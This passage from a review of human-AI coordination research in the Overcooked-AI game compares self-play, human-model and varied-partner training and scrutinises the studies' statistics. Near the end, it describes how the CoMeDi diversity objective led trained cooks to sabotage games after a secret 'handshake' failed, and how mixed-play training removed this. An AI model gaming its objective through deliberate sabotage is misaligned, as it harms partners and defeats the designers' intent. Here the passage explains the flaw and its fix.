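For the test with real partners, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59, again on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens, in the same order, with only one type of agent, either the self-play agent, the population agent or the human-model agent. Nobody played with the imitator or the planners.

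When paired with people, the human-model agent earned more reward than both the self-play agent and the population agent in three of the kitchens, and about as much as the better of them in the other two. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, showed that the type of agent affected the reward ($F(2,224)=6.49$, $p<.01$). In pairwise comparisons, the human-model agent's lead was statistically significant over both the self-play agent ($p=.01$) and the population agent ($p<.01$).

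These tests pool data from the five kitchens. One reviewer pointed out that, in the submitted version, the error bars did not overlap in only two kitchens. So the study gives fair evidence that the human-model agent is the better partner overall, but much weaker evidence about any one kitchen. Another reviewer worried that the human pairs had played the kitchens in a fixed order, since people improve with practice. The user study kept that order. Practice can't explain the difference between the agents, because everyone had the same amount, but it makes the kitchens hard to compare.

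The main result also depends on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues reviewed the recordings and removed broken games, such as those in which the person did nothing. They also removed games in which the person seemed not to be trying to cook, and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They guessed that these players, who knew their partner was a program, were testing where it would fail. In all, they removed 15 games with population agents, 11 with self-play agents and 15 with human-model agents, or roughly one game in seven.

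With the uncooperative games included, the lead over the population agent was still significant at $p<.01$, but the lead over the self-play agent fell just short, at $p=.06$. (The overall test gave $F(2,250)=4.10$. The paper prints $p<.01$ for this as well, but the value that goes with this $F$ is about $.018$.)

Leaving those games out is defensible, because someone who is trying to break an agent is not playing a common-payoff game with it. But the agent might also have caused the behaviour. If it stands in a doorway for half a minute, a person may well give up on making soup and start testing how it reacts, and removing that game hides one of the agent's failures. Carroll and colleagues removed similar numbers of games for the three agents, so there is no sign that the exclusions strongly favoured one of them. Still, the central comparison between self-play and human-model training depends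 on a judgment they made after the games were over, so the evidence from people is weaker than the $p=.01$ suggests.

The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people adapt. A person who keeps running into a self-play agent works out what it is trying to do and makes room for it, which the proxy cannot do. This mostly helps the self-play agents, because a partner of the human-model agent has less to work out. The human-model agent also can't have learned to count on such adjustments, because its training clone never made any.

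Two other differences may have contributed. The clone was a worse model of the 60 people than of the proxy, as Carroll and colleagues expected. They also improved the training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations, so the simulated agents differed slightly from those in the user study.

In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two seats in Asymmetric Advantages, people paired with the human-model agent scored significantly more than pairs of people had. An imitator usually can't do better than the players it copies, so Carroll and colleagues infer that the human-model agent would have beaten an imitator there too. They speculate that results differed between kitchens because the clone and the reinforcement learning were both good in these cases but not in the others. In the other seat of Asymmetric Advantages, the training had gone poorly, and the agent left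 most of the work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of people, so an agent trained with it still had the wrong expectations. The clones' low scores in those two kitchens fit this explanation, but Carroll and colleagues did not vary the quality of the clone separately to check it.

### Predicting what people do

Carroll and colleagues measured how well each program predicted the people in the study by its cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the program's policy gave to the action the person took. A lower loss means better prediction. A policy that gives all six actions the same probability has a loss of $\ln 6$, or about 1.8.

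The two clones predicted people decently, but the self-play and population agents did so badly, often giving almost no probability to what the person did next. A single such case can dominate the average loss, since $-\ln q$ grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so Carroll and colleagues counted any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. This caps the loss for one action at about 6.9. The cap lowers the measured loss of the self-play and population agents more than that of the clones, whose worst predictions still gave the person's action a probability of around 0.01.

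Carroll and colleagues think this explains the scores. In their view, self-play agents do badly because they are in effect using a bad model of the person, and the human-model agent does better because it expects its partner to act like the clone. The finding fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. A self-play agent never uses its policy to predict its partner, and in the earlier example of the bold and cautious plans, an agent could predict its partner badly and lose nothing. To establish the explanation, you would have to show that agents lose points at the moments when their implicit predictions fail.

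### What the agents did in the kitchen

The nearest thing to such a link comes from watching the games. Carroll and colleagues label this part of their paper as speculation and give no counts. It is the source for the two self-play habits described above, waiting at the top pot in Asymmetric Advantages and insisting on one direction round the ring. Carroll and colleagues saw similar behaviour with the proxy and with real people. The population agents also failed in similar ways, although the details differed.

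The human-model agent behaved differently in the same kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages it used both pots, depending on the situation. In Coordination Ring it sometimes led and sometimes followed. It took the shorter way round when carrying a dish to collect a soup, even if a person was standing there, but tended to go whichever way the person had chosen when carrying onions. Carroll and colleagues think this flexibility explains the higher scores.

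The one-pot habit, however, is a doubtful example of reliance on an optimal partner. Gessler and colleagues report that their newer self-play agents use both pots in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring to cook several soups at once, which earlier policies had struggled to do. If two pots are better than one, the 2019 agents had not found the team-optimal plan in Asymmetric Advantages. They were relying on their partner to follow an inferior plan that they happened to have learned together. The agents still had a mistaken expectation of their partner, which matches the other half of Carroll and colleagues' description, that such agents treat the partner as similar to themselves. But better training could have removed this particular mistake without any human data.

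### Human habits or varied practice?

Practising with the clone exposed the agent both to how people tend to cook and to a partner less predictable than its own copy. Late in training, the copy does nearly the same thing every time. The clone picks its actions at random from a probability distribution and makes mistakes, so the pair ends up in many situations that two experts would never reach. Practice in those situations may help the agent do better with any new partner, human or not.

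Carroll and colleagues themselves raise this rival explanation, under which the clone needs to be varied but doesn't need to resemble people. They thought it unlikely from the start and give two results against it.

Population-based training is supposed to produce more robust agents than self-play, but the population agents had the same trouble with the human proxy and with people. This is weak evidence against population-based training, because the population had only three members. They had networks of the same design and learned by playing with each other, and nothing in the method rewarded them for being different. They could easily have settled on the same habits, in which case each would have trained with partners hardly more varied than a self-play agent's.

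The planners provide better evidence that a wrong expectation about the partner is enough by itself to cause a large drop in score. A coupled planner works out a new plan from whatever state it is in, so no state is unfamiliar to it, yet its score still fell sharply with the proxy. This result covers only two kitchens and a program that had no training. It also doesn't show how much of the self-play agents' drop came from a wrong expectation, because those agents faced unfamiliar states as well.

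The loops are some evidence to the contrary. The human-model planner, which had a clone's habits but not its randomness, did badly, while the human-model agent, which had both, did well. The two programs differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it suggests that information about people was not enough without the variety that randomness adds.

To separate the explanations, an experimenter would need a training partner that is as varied as the clone but unlike a person, and would then compare how agents trained with each partner perform with real people. The 2019 study had no such partner, and later researchers have approached the question in other ways. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance. They proposed training a single agent to cook in any kitchen, whereas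 each agent in the 2019 study had learned only one. Such an agent couldn't rely on habits that suit a particular map, and they thought it might have to learn to coordinate the way people do.

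## Training with models of human behaviour

A human model can take the seat that the agent's copy occupies in self-play. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, describe the usual procedure, which is also how Carroll and colleagues made their human-model agent:

1. Record people playing the game together.
2. Fit a model $\hat h$ to the recordings.
3. Treat the model as part of the environment.
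4. Use reinforcement learning to find the policy that earns the most in this environment.

The third step leaves a game for one player, because the model never changes. If $T$ is the transition rule and $r$ the reward, the one-player game has the rules

$$T_{\hat h}(s'\mid s,x)=\sum_y \hat h(y\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,x,y),\qquad r_{\hat h}(s,x)=\sum_y \hat h(y\mid s)\,r(s,x,y),$$

where $x$ is the agent's action and $y$ the partner's. The best policy in this game is $BR(\hat h)$, the best response to the model. Training proceeds as in self-play, except that the weights on the partner's actions now come from the model and stay fixed.

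A real person could not be the partner throughout training. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), each agent that learned from human data trained for 150 million timesteps. At one round of 400 timesteps a minute, a person would have to play day and night for about 260 days to train one agent.

Errors in a human model do more damage when an agent trains with it than when it is used only for prediction, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour scores well with the model. If the model always steps aside in a doorway, the agent will learn to walk straight at it. Yang and colleagues point out that this search also takes the agent and the model into situations that two people rarely get into, where the model is based on the least data.

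### What a clone gets wrong

Behaviour cloning makes no assumption about what people want or how well they play, so the clone must learn entirely from recordings of their play. When it makes a slightly unusual move, it can reach a state that appears in none of the recordings. Its next move is then little better than a guess, and may take it even further from the recorded states. A person in the same position would notice the mistake and correct it. This is one reason clones tend to play worse than the people they copy.

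A single clone also averages the behaviour of the players it was trained on. Suppose half of them went clockwise round the Coordination Ring kitchen and half went anticlockwise. The clone gives each direction a probability of about one half. Unless the current state shows which way it was heading, it may turn back halfway round, which none of the players did. An agent that trains with this clone therefore practises with a partner that behaves unlike any of them.

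*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared games played by the 2019 clones with games played by people, and found that the clones covered only a narrow part of the range of human play.

### Noisy rationality

The main alternative needs no recordings of the task. It assumes that the person wants a high score and makes random mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. In the standard version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, is

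$$p(\tau)\ \propto\ \exp\Bigl\{\beta\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at timestep $t$, $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and $\beta$ sets how rational the person is. At $\beta=0$ she is equally likely to do anything. As $\beta$ grows, the best trajectories take up nearly all the probability, so the optimal-partner assumption is the extreme case of this model. (Researchers also use the formula in reverse, to infer a person's goals from her actions.)

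Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show what goes wrong. The formula describes a person who follows one fixed, randomised policy, and it follows that

$$p(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{all earlier states and actions})=p(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Given the current state, the partner's earlier actions don't help predict what she will do next, so her mistakes are independent of one another.

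Their example is a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but she takes A four days in a row. Boltzmann rationality still predicts B for the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first. Anyone who had watched her would predict A. She may like the view or may never have found the shorter route. Either way, the deviation is systematic, so it will happen again.

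This is a serious gap for a cooking partner, because random mistakes partly cancel out over a long game, while a habit repeatedly loses the team the same points until the agent allows for it. The formula also doesn't capture conventions. If both directions round a kitchen are equally good, it gives each a probability of one half on every lap, even when the person has gone clockwise on the last ten.

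### Choosing a policy once

Laidlaw and Dragan repair this by applying the same exponential rule to policies. In their model, the Boltzmann policy distribution, a person has the policy $\pi$ with probability

$$p(\pi)\ \propto\ \exp\{\beta J(\pi)\},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of the policy. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones. But the person in effect draws a policy once and then sticks to it, so each action is evidence about which policy she has.

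The walk to work illustrates the difference, using invented numbers. Suppose a person takes her usual route 90% of the time and each of the two others 5% of the time. Before seeing her, you think her usual route is B with probability 0.7, A with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.1. The probability that she takes A on the first day is then 0.22. If she does, Bayes' rule raises the probability that A is her usual route from 0.2 to $0.18/0.22\approx0.82$, and the probability that she takes it on the second day to about 0.75. After four days of A, the probability that she takes it on the fifth is about 0.90, whereas under Boltzmann rationality it would still be 0.22.

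A kitchen has too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes in the state and a list of random numbers $z$, and returns action probabilities. Each value of $z$ gives a different cook, who keeps the same habits for the whole round. Training rewards the network for producing cooks that score well and differ from one another. It uses the game's rules and reward, but no data from human play.

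They tested prediction on recordings of real people in three of the 2019 kitchens. Boltzmann rationality and a self-play policy both predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did almost as well as a clone trained on many recorded games, even though it had only the moves made so far in the current game, which lasted under three minutes.

The collaboration test used only a human proxy. The agent trained with a clone did better than the self-play agent in all three kitchens, as in 2019. An agent trained with Boltzmann-rational partners tended to do badly. An agent trained with partners drawn from the policy distribution, without any human data, did consistently better than the Boltzmann-trained agent and came close to the clone-trained one.

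Laidlaw and Dragan trained some agents with a memory of the partner's earlier moves and some without, and the two kinds scored about the same. This makes the agents' success harder to interpret, because memory should have helped if the benefit came from recognising the partner's habits during the game. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train. It's also possible that the agents gained mostly from practising with many different cooks.

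### Starting the clone from optimal play

Yang and colleagues combine the two approaches. A clone usually starts as a neural network with random settings, which amounts to a prior belief that people act at random. Most people are closer to optimal than to random, so Yang and colleagues start with the network of a trained self-play agent and adjust it to fit the recordings. They call this the optimal behaviour prior. Because the network can already make soup, the scarce human data is needed only to capture how people fall short of optimal play.

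Yang and colleagues tested it in a harder setting than the 2019 experiments, with one model that had to work in any of about $10^{13}$ small kitchens. The clone received the full state because it could not rely on the hand-made summary of the kitchen that Carroll and colleagues had given theirs. The test partner was a simulated human, a planning program that picks its next task greedily and waits on half of all timesteps. Yang and colleagues chose that rate to match real recordings, in which people waited 40% to 65% of the time because the game runs so fast. No people took part, and the partner was not a proxy cloned from people. The training data came from one game in each of 40 random kitchens.

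The plain clone never delivered a soup when paired with its copy in the five test kitchens. Clones that started from optimal play scored much closer to the simulated human. Yet the plain clone did slightly better on cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of prediction, with 1.60 against 1.70 for the clone that started from optimal play. (A third version, which adjusted only the network's last layer, had 1.61.) The plain clone achieved its low loss by giving too much probability to waiting. A partner model can therefore predict well on average and still be useless at the important moments, when the person moves.

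Yang and colleagues then trained an agent with each model and paired each agent with the simulated human. Agents trained with the improved clones scored highest in almost all the kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. The agent trained with the plain clone did worse than the self-play agent.

Like all the agents trained with human models, that agent started as a copy of the self-play agent. Training with a bad human model therefore made it a worse partner than it had been at the start.

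However, the choice of simulated human favours self-play. The simulated human's only fault is that it is slow. It has no preferred direction or odd habits, and it doesn't overlook the best plan, so an agent that assumes an optimal partner is wrong about its speed but right about nearly everything else. Yang and colleagues say that real people and self-play agents also seem to differ little in strategy in these simple kitchens. That is harder to reconcile with the collisions and ignored pots that Carroll and colleagues described.

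### Partners who want something else

All the models so far except cloning assume that the person is trying to maximise the score. Yu and colleagues drop this assumption and use a kitchen called Distant Tomato to explain why. It accepts two orders, three-onion soup and three-tomato soup. The tomatoes are further away, so tomato soup takes many extra steps.

Yu and colleagues first trained an agent by fictitious co-play, in which an agent practises with a pool of separately trained self-play agents. Every agent in the pool had learned to cook only onions, because that earns the most. The finished agent had therefore never trained with a partner who wanted tomatoes. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent carries on as it did in training and drops an onion into her pot, making a mixture that matches neither order and is worth nothing.

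The partners in the pool varied, but they all pursued the same reward, so none of them differed in the way this person does. The agent's mistake also ruins a plan that would have succeeded if the agent had done nothing.

The remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives simulated partners tastes of their own. Each one maximises a private reward

$$R_w(s,x,y)=w\cdot\phi(s,x,y),$$

where $\phi$ counts events in the kitchen, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and $w$ is a list of weights that says how much this partner likes or dislikes each event. The method has these steps:

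1. Draw many lists of weights at random.
2. For each list, train a pair in which one player maximises the private reward and the other maximises the real score.
3. Keep the partners whose event counts differ most, and discard near-duplicates.
4. Add partners trained on the real score, so that they make up half the pool.
5. Train the final agent to earn the highest real score with partners drawn from this pool.

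Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed human policy, some private reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. A reward that is always zero meets this condition, since it gives the partner no reason to change what she is doing, so the result is weaker than it sounds. The theorem doesn't guarantee that random weights on a few hand-picked kitchen events will produce partners who resemble people. It also covers only people who don't adapt to the agent.

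The new agent did little better than its rivals when paired with the human proxies from 2019. It scored about 300 in one seat of Asymmetric Advantages, against 292 for the best rival, and roughly equalled the best rivals in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Those proxies are a limited test, though, because they exist only for kitchens without tomatoes and, as Yu and colleagues had found, their play is narrow.

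The difference was much larger with scripted partners. When paired with a program that only puts tomatoes into pots, the agent scored 278 in Distant Tomato, while the rivals scored between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues made sure no script matched a training partner, but they wrote the scripts to have strong preferences, which is what their method prepares agents for.

They also recruited 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. In a free-play stage, people ranked the hidden-utility agent as clearly more helpful than its rivals. In a second stage they tried to score as high as possible:

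- In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, all the agents scored about the same. In Counter Circuit the hidden-utility agent did significantly better, and passed onions over the counter more often.
- In Distant Tomato, some people still preferred tomatoes. When a pot already held some, the hidden-utility agent put in a wrong ingredient 0.21 times on average, against about 0.4 for the others. It added a tomato correctly 1.41 times on average, and the others never did so.
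- With people who preferred onions in that kitchen, it scored 340, within the rivals' range of 325 to 344. It had learned to follow the tomato cooks without becoming a worse partner for the onion cooks.
- In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, it scored 383 against at most 324.

The tomato result is good evidence that the method fixes the failure it was designed for. The Many Orders result is weaker evidence about preferences, because the rival agents mostly ignored the middle pot, and using all three pots is an effective plan for anyone. Part of that lead may come from finding a better plan.

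*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same kind of partner. Its program is given records of earlier rounds with its current partner and learns to predict what an agent trained specially for that partner would do next. This lets it adjust to a new partner over a few rounds without further training. The paper reports that people in its study found the program more adaptive and reliable than rival agents.

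### A model that generates partners

Liang and colleagues get varied simulated partners from recorded play, rather than by inventing tastes for them. The recordings can come from people, simulated agents or both. The method, GAMMA, trains a generative model with two parts. An encoder compresses a recorded round into 16 numbers, $z$, that capture a player's style. A decoder takes $z$ and the round so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training rewards accurate predictions and pushes the values of $z$ towards a standard bell-curve distribution. As a result, a new $z$ drawn at random from that distribution will usually make the decoder act like a sensible cook, often with a style between those of recorded players.

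The agent then practises with a new cook $h_z$ in every round, to find

$$\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[J(a,h_z)\bigr].$$

As in the Boltzmann policy distribution, $z$ stays fixed for the round, so the partner behaves consistently. A single clone has no such variable.

Because there are few human recordings, Liang and colleagues first train the model on 100,000 simulated rounds. They then adjust it with the human recordings, encode those recordings to find the average human $z$, and draw training partners from around that point.

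In tests with a human proxy, agents that trained with generated partners did as well as or better than agents that trained directly with the simulated population. Liang and colleagues didn't use the proxy to rank the agents trained on human data, because a proxy favours agents that practised with a clone. Their supplementary results support this decision. In Counter Circuit, the human-tuned agent ended up no better with the proxy than the agent trained with a single clone, but with people it scored 91 and the clone-trained agent scored 54.

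The study with people had 80 participants, who played rounds of one minute with nine agents in random order. It used Counter Circuit and a new version of that kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, where players choose between onion and tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can spoil the pot. These are the average scores for six of the agents:

| Training partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
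|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Maximum-entropy population | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generated from the maximum-entropy population | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| One human clone | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated from human recordings alone | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generated from the maximum-entropy population, tuned with human recordings | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

(A maximum-entropy population consists of simulated partners that earned a bonus in training for varied behaviour.)

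The human-tuned agent came first in both kitchens, but its lead over the clone-trained agent in Multi-strategy Counter was not statistically significant ($p=0.43$). Liang and colleagues write that the human-tuned agent beat the most competitive earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but the scores they report show leads of about 20% and 9%.

A generative model can only produce variations on the behaviour in its data. One of the simulated populations never used tomatoes in Multi-strategy Counter, and the model trained on it didn't either. An agent trained with that model scored 35 with people, compared with 27 for the agent trained directly with the population.

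### Human data or simulated partners?

The clone-trained agent beat the one trained with the maximum-entropy population by 21 points in Multi-strategy Counter but lost to it by 23 in Counter Circuit. Human recordings may matter more when a kitchen offers choices, such as which soup to make, that simulated partners tend to make in the same way. The recordings also differed. Liang and colleagues collected new ones for Multi-strategy Counter but used the 2019 games for Counter Circuit, where Carroll and colleagues had already found that clones modelled people poorly.

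One clone and a large population also differ in both where the partners come from and how many there are, so comparing them mixes the two effects. The fairest comparison in the table is between the two agents that trained with partners generated from the maximum-entropy population, one with human tuning and one without. Tuning added 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in Multi-strategy Counter. Liang and colleagues report no test of this difference. Judging by their standard errors, the first gain is probably real, while the second is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 4 points.

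Later work has improved the simulated side. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, keep a generative model of the maximum-entropy population and add a second learner, which searches for the $z$ that gives the agent the most trouble. It looks for partners with a large gap

$$J(h_z,h_z)-J(a,h_z),$$

those who do well with their own copy and badly with the agent. Like other measures based on regret, this gap gives no weight to a partner who does badly with everyone. And because the generative model stays fixed and learned only from cooperative play, the search can't turn up saboteurs. In live tests with people, Chaudhary and colleagues report better results than five earlier methods, one of them from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 study.

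In a recent comparison with real participants, an agent trained with simulated partners did better than the 2019 approach to human data. This doesn't show that human data are useless, because the new agent also had a better way of choosing its partners than the 2019 method did. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested six agents with 73 people, but all six trained with simulated partners, so the study doesn't show what human recordings would add. On present evidence, a single clone is no longer the best training partner, but a small amount of human data can still improve a good simulated population.

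### When a human model does harm

Let $m$ be the agent trained with a human model $\hat h$, $s$ the self-play agent, and $h$ the real person. The model does harm when $J(m,h)<J(s,h)$. A short argument shows when this can't happen. Suppose that, for every policy the agent might have, its score with the model is within $\varepsilon$ of its score with the person. Write $g$ for the best response to the person. If training has found the best response to the model, then

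$$J(m,h)\ \ge\ J(m,\hat h)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ J(g,\hat h)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ J(g,h)-2\varepsilon.$$

So the regret of $m$ is at most $2\varepsilon$, and $m$ can do worse than $s$ only if the regret of $s$ is less than $2\varepsilon$. Training with a crude model is therefore safe when self-play fails badly, but it risks doing worse than self-play when self-play is already close to optimal.

The direction of an error in predicting the partner matters as well as its size. In the earlier example of the bold and cautious plans, a self-play agent assumes $p=1$, chooses the bold plan and earns 4.5 with a person who does her part half the time ($p=0.5$). Suppose an agent instead uses a human model that estimates $p$ at 0.2. This estimate is closer to the truth, but it is below the threshold of 2/7, so the agent chooses the cautious plan and earns only 3.

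Clones usually play worse than the people they copy, so agents trained with them tend to expect too little of a human partner. If a clone never picks up the onions that the agent leaves on the counter, the agent learns to carry them round itself, and it keeps doing so with a person who would have taken them. In an extreme case, the plain clone in Yang and colleagues' experiment could not finish a single soup. Yang and colleagues conclude that assuming an optimal partner works well in Overcooked-AI when no sufficiently good human model is available.

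So far, the evidence of actual harm comes from simulated partners, namely their waiting planner and the human proxy that got stuck in loops with Carroll and colleagues' human-model planner. The 2019 study with people showed no clear harm in any kitchen, even the two where the clone was very poor. Liang and colleagues didn't include a self-play agent. A poor model is most likely to do harm with people who know the best plan, agree on how to carry it out and are merely slow. When a person has her own choice of soup or direction round the ring, a self-play agent can be wrong about that choice, which is what it most needs to know. Even a clumsy clone may have learned it from the recordings.

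## Training with varied simulated partners

A human model can do harm when it is wrong about people, so Strouse and colleagues tried to do without one. They reasoned that self-play agents fail with people because they have trained with only one partner. If so, training an agent with many different partners might be enough, even if none of them imitates a person.

Their method, fictitious co-play, works as follows:

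1. Train 32 agents by ordinary self-play. They differ only in the random numbers that set up their networks.
2. Keep three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that earned about half of the final reward, and the finished agent.
3. Freeze all 96 versions, so that they stop learning.
4. Train one new agent, drawing its partner at random from this pool in every round.

If $b_{i,k}$ is version $k$ of agent $i$, the new agent's target is

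$$\arg\max_a\ \frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{k=1}^{3}J(a,b_{i,k}),$$

where self-play would maximize $J(a,a)$. The 32 separate runs can settle on different conventions, and the three versions differ in skill. The pool therefore relaxes two parts of the optimal-partner assumption, that the partner is competent and that she uses the same convention. The earlier versions cost nothing extra, since they come up in the course of training anyway. The new agent's network has a memory, so it can respond to what its partner has done so far in the round.

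Freezing the partners matters because, if they kept learning, they would adapt to the new agent's habits and it would have less reason to adapt to theirs. Something similar happens in population play, where 32 agents learn together in random pairs. Strouse and colleagues say that in common-payoff games this encourages all the agents to play alike. A frozen partner that walks anticlockwise round the Coordination Ring kitchen keeps doing so however often it collides with the agent. The agent can avoid the collisions only by going the same way, and it may have to go the other way with the next partner.

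### Weak partners and expert partners

Strouse and colleagues tested which training partners mattered by leaving some out. They paired each resulting agent with a human proxy, with 60 new self-play agents of varied skill and design, and with untrained networks. The score is the number of soups delivered in 540 timesteps, averaged over the five kitchens.

| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished agents only | Finished agents only, with varied networks |
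|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

(In the last column, the partners' networks differed in size and in whether they had a memory. Adding this variety to the full pool didn't help.)

The agent in the middle column trained with 32 experts from separate runs, but never with a partner that failed to do its part. With an untrained partner, it delivered one soup, while the agent trained with the full pool delivered almost nine. Presumably the first agent had learned to leave some of the work to its partner and kept waiting for the partner to do it.

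The size of the pool mattered less than whether it included partners of lower skill. With only four self-play runs, which gave 12 partners, fictitious co-play delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, far more than the agent trained with 32 experts. The score rose to 10.6 with 32 runs and then levelled off, at 10.4 with 64 runs and 10.8 with 128.

Conventions may still matter despite this result. Kitchens like these offer only a few, such as two directions and two pots, so a handful of runs may already cover them. The proxy is also a poor cook in two of the kitchens, which favours agents that have practised with poor cooks. Because Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained versions together, we can't tell from the test which of the two helped more.

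### A study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute rounds with a random sequence of kitchens and agents, and after every second round said which of the last two partners they preferred. Because the same people played with every type of agent, differences in skill between people affect the comparison less than in the 2019 study. People earned ten cents per soup, and the average bonus of \$6.74 implies that a team delivered between three and four soups per round.

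The fictitious co-play agent scored higher with people than the self-play agent, the population-play agent and an agent trained with a human clone ($p<.001$ for each). None of these agents outscored it in any kitchen. It also scored higher with people than the version trained only with fully trained agents ($p<.001$), so the benefit of training with weak partners was not limited to tests with the proxy.

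The agent trained with the clone still beat the self-play agent ($p<.001$). This supports Carroll and colleagues' main finding more strongly than their own user study did, because the result there depended on which games they excluded. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and trained this clone on half of the data, so it had even less to learn from than the 2019 clones. The study therefore shows that a large, varied pool is better than one crude human model, but a better human model might have done better.

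Population play also beat self-play here and delivered about as many soups as the agent trained with the clone. Strouse and colleagues suspect that the three-member population used in 2019 was too small to stay varied, so its failure is now very weak evidence against training with varied partners.

People preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others, although its lead over the clone-trained agent was narrow ($p=.047$). The clone-trained and population-play agents scored about the same, but people preferred the clone-trained agent ($p=.003$), so their preferences evidently depended on more than score.

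The recordings provide measurements of two habits that Carroll and colleagues had described only from watching games. The first is how evenly a player uses the pots. In kitchens with two pots, Strouse and colleagues calculated the difference between the two pots' shares of use, so 0 means equal use and 1 means the player used only one pot. People averaged 0.14 and the fictitious co-play agent 0.11. All the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

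The second is how often each agent moved. The fictitious co-play agent moved on 35% of timesteps, more than any other agent in every layout except Forced Coordination. Strouse and colleagues read this as a sign of fewer collisions, because a blocked cook stays where it is. This measure is indirect, since an agent could also move a lot by wandering, but it agrees with what participants wrote afterwards. One wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to walk round her, while others got stuck until she moved. People moved rarely, and a self-play agent never sees its copy do that in training.

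### Rewarding variety

Fictitious co-play leaves the variety of conventions to chance. If most self-play runs arrive at the same convention, more runs mostly add copies of it, and Strouse and colleagues concede that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of partners. Every partner also learns from the game's own reward. Yu and colleagues objected to this and designed partners with private preferences.

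A maximum-entropy population gives its members a bonus for differing. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, write the partners' objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\bigl(r_t+\alpha H(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average of the partners' policies, $H$ is the entropy of that average policy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. For example, two partners might each have to choose between going clockwise and anticlockwise. If both always go clockwise, so does the average policy, and the bonus is zero. If one always goes clockwise and the other always goes anticlockwise, the average is an even split, with an entropy of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

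However, two partners who each toss a coin at that point earn exactly the same bonus, because the average can be the same whether cooks have firm but different habits or keep changing their minds. Only the task reward discourages indecision, since cooks who keep turning round deliver fewer soups.

The evidence on this method is mixed. In Liang and colleagues' study with people, the agent trained with a maximum-entropy population did far better than the fictitious co-play agent. When Kang and colleagues reran both methods, fictitious co-play did better in simulation, but they gave it 30 partners and the maximum-entropy method only four.

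### Looking for incompatible conventions

Different actions don't always amount to a different convention. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe two pairs of cooks who divide the work the same way but walk different routes to the pots. If the pairs swapped a cook, both would work just as well. A measure that compares actions would still count the pairs as different, and an agent that trained with both would learn little from the second.

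Their method, CoMeDi, therefore compares scores. It builds up a set $D$ of conventions one at a time. Each new convention $\pi$ should score well with its own copy and badly with whichever earlier convention suits it best:

$$J(\pi,\pi)-\alpha\max_{\pi'\in D}J(\pi,\pi').$$

The second term is a cross-play score. If it is high, the new convention works with one of the earlier ones and is therefore redundant.

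Taken literally, this objective rewards sabotage. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook that begins by putting a plate in an odd place, which its copy has learned to pick up. If its partner leaves the plate there, the cook can tell that the partner follows another convention, and it deliberately ruins the game. They call this signal a handshake. It lets a pair that cooks in the ordinary way get a very low cross-play score and be mistaken for a new convention. Practising with such partners would teach the agent nothing about how people differ, because people don't sabotage a task when a partner misses a secret signal.

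The remedy is to make the signal unreliable. In mixed-play, a round begins with moves drawn from both self-play and cross-play, so the kitchen can look as it would after a failed handshake. At a random moment, without notice, the round switches to pure self-play, and from then on the cook earns points for cooking well. A cook that reacts to a missed signal with sabotage now loses points, so it learns to keep cooperating in good faith.

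Sarkar and colleagues then trained a single agent to score well with a copy of itself while imitating every convention in the set. With 25 users, it scored significantly higher than both an agent trained by self-play and one trained with partners chosen for their different actions, and users rated it more highly. The main comparison didn't include fictitious co-play or an agent trained on human data. The partners in the set had all learned to cook well, so the result suggests that variety in conventions helps even without weak partners.

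### Blocking part of the kitchen

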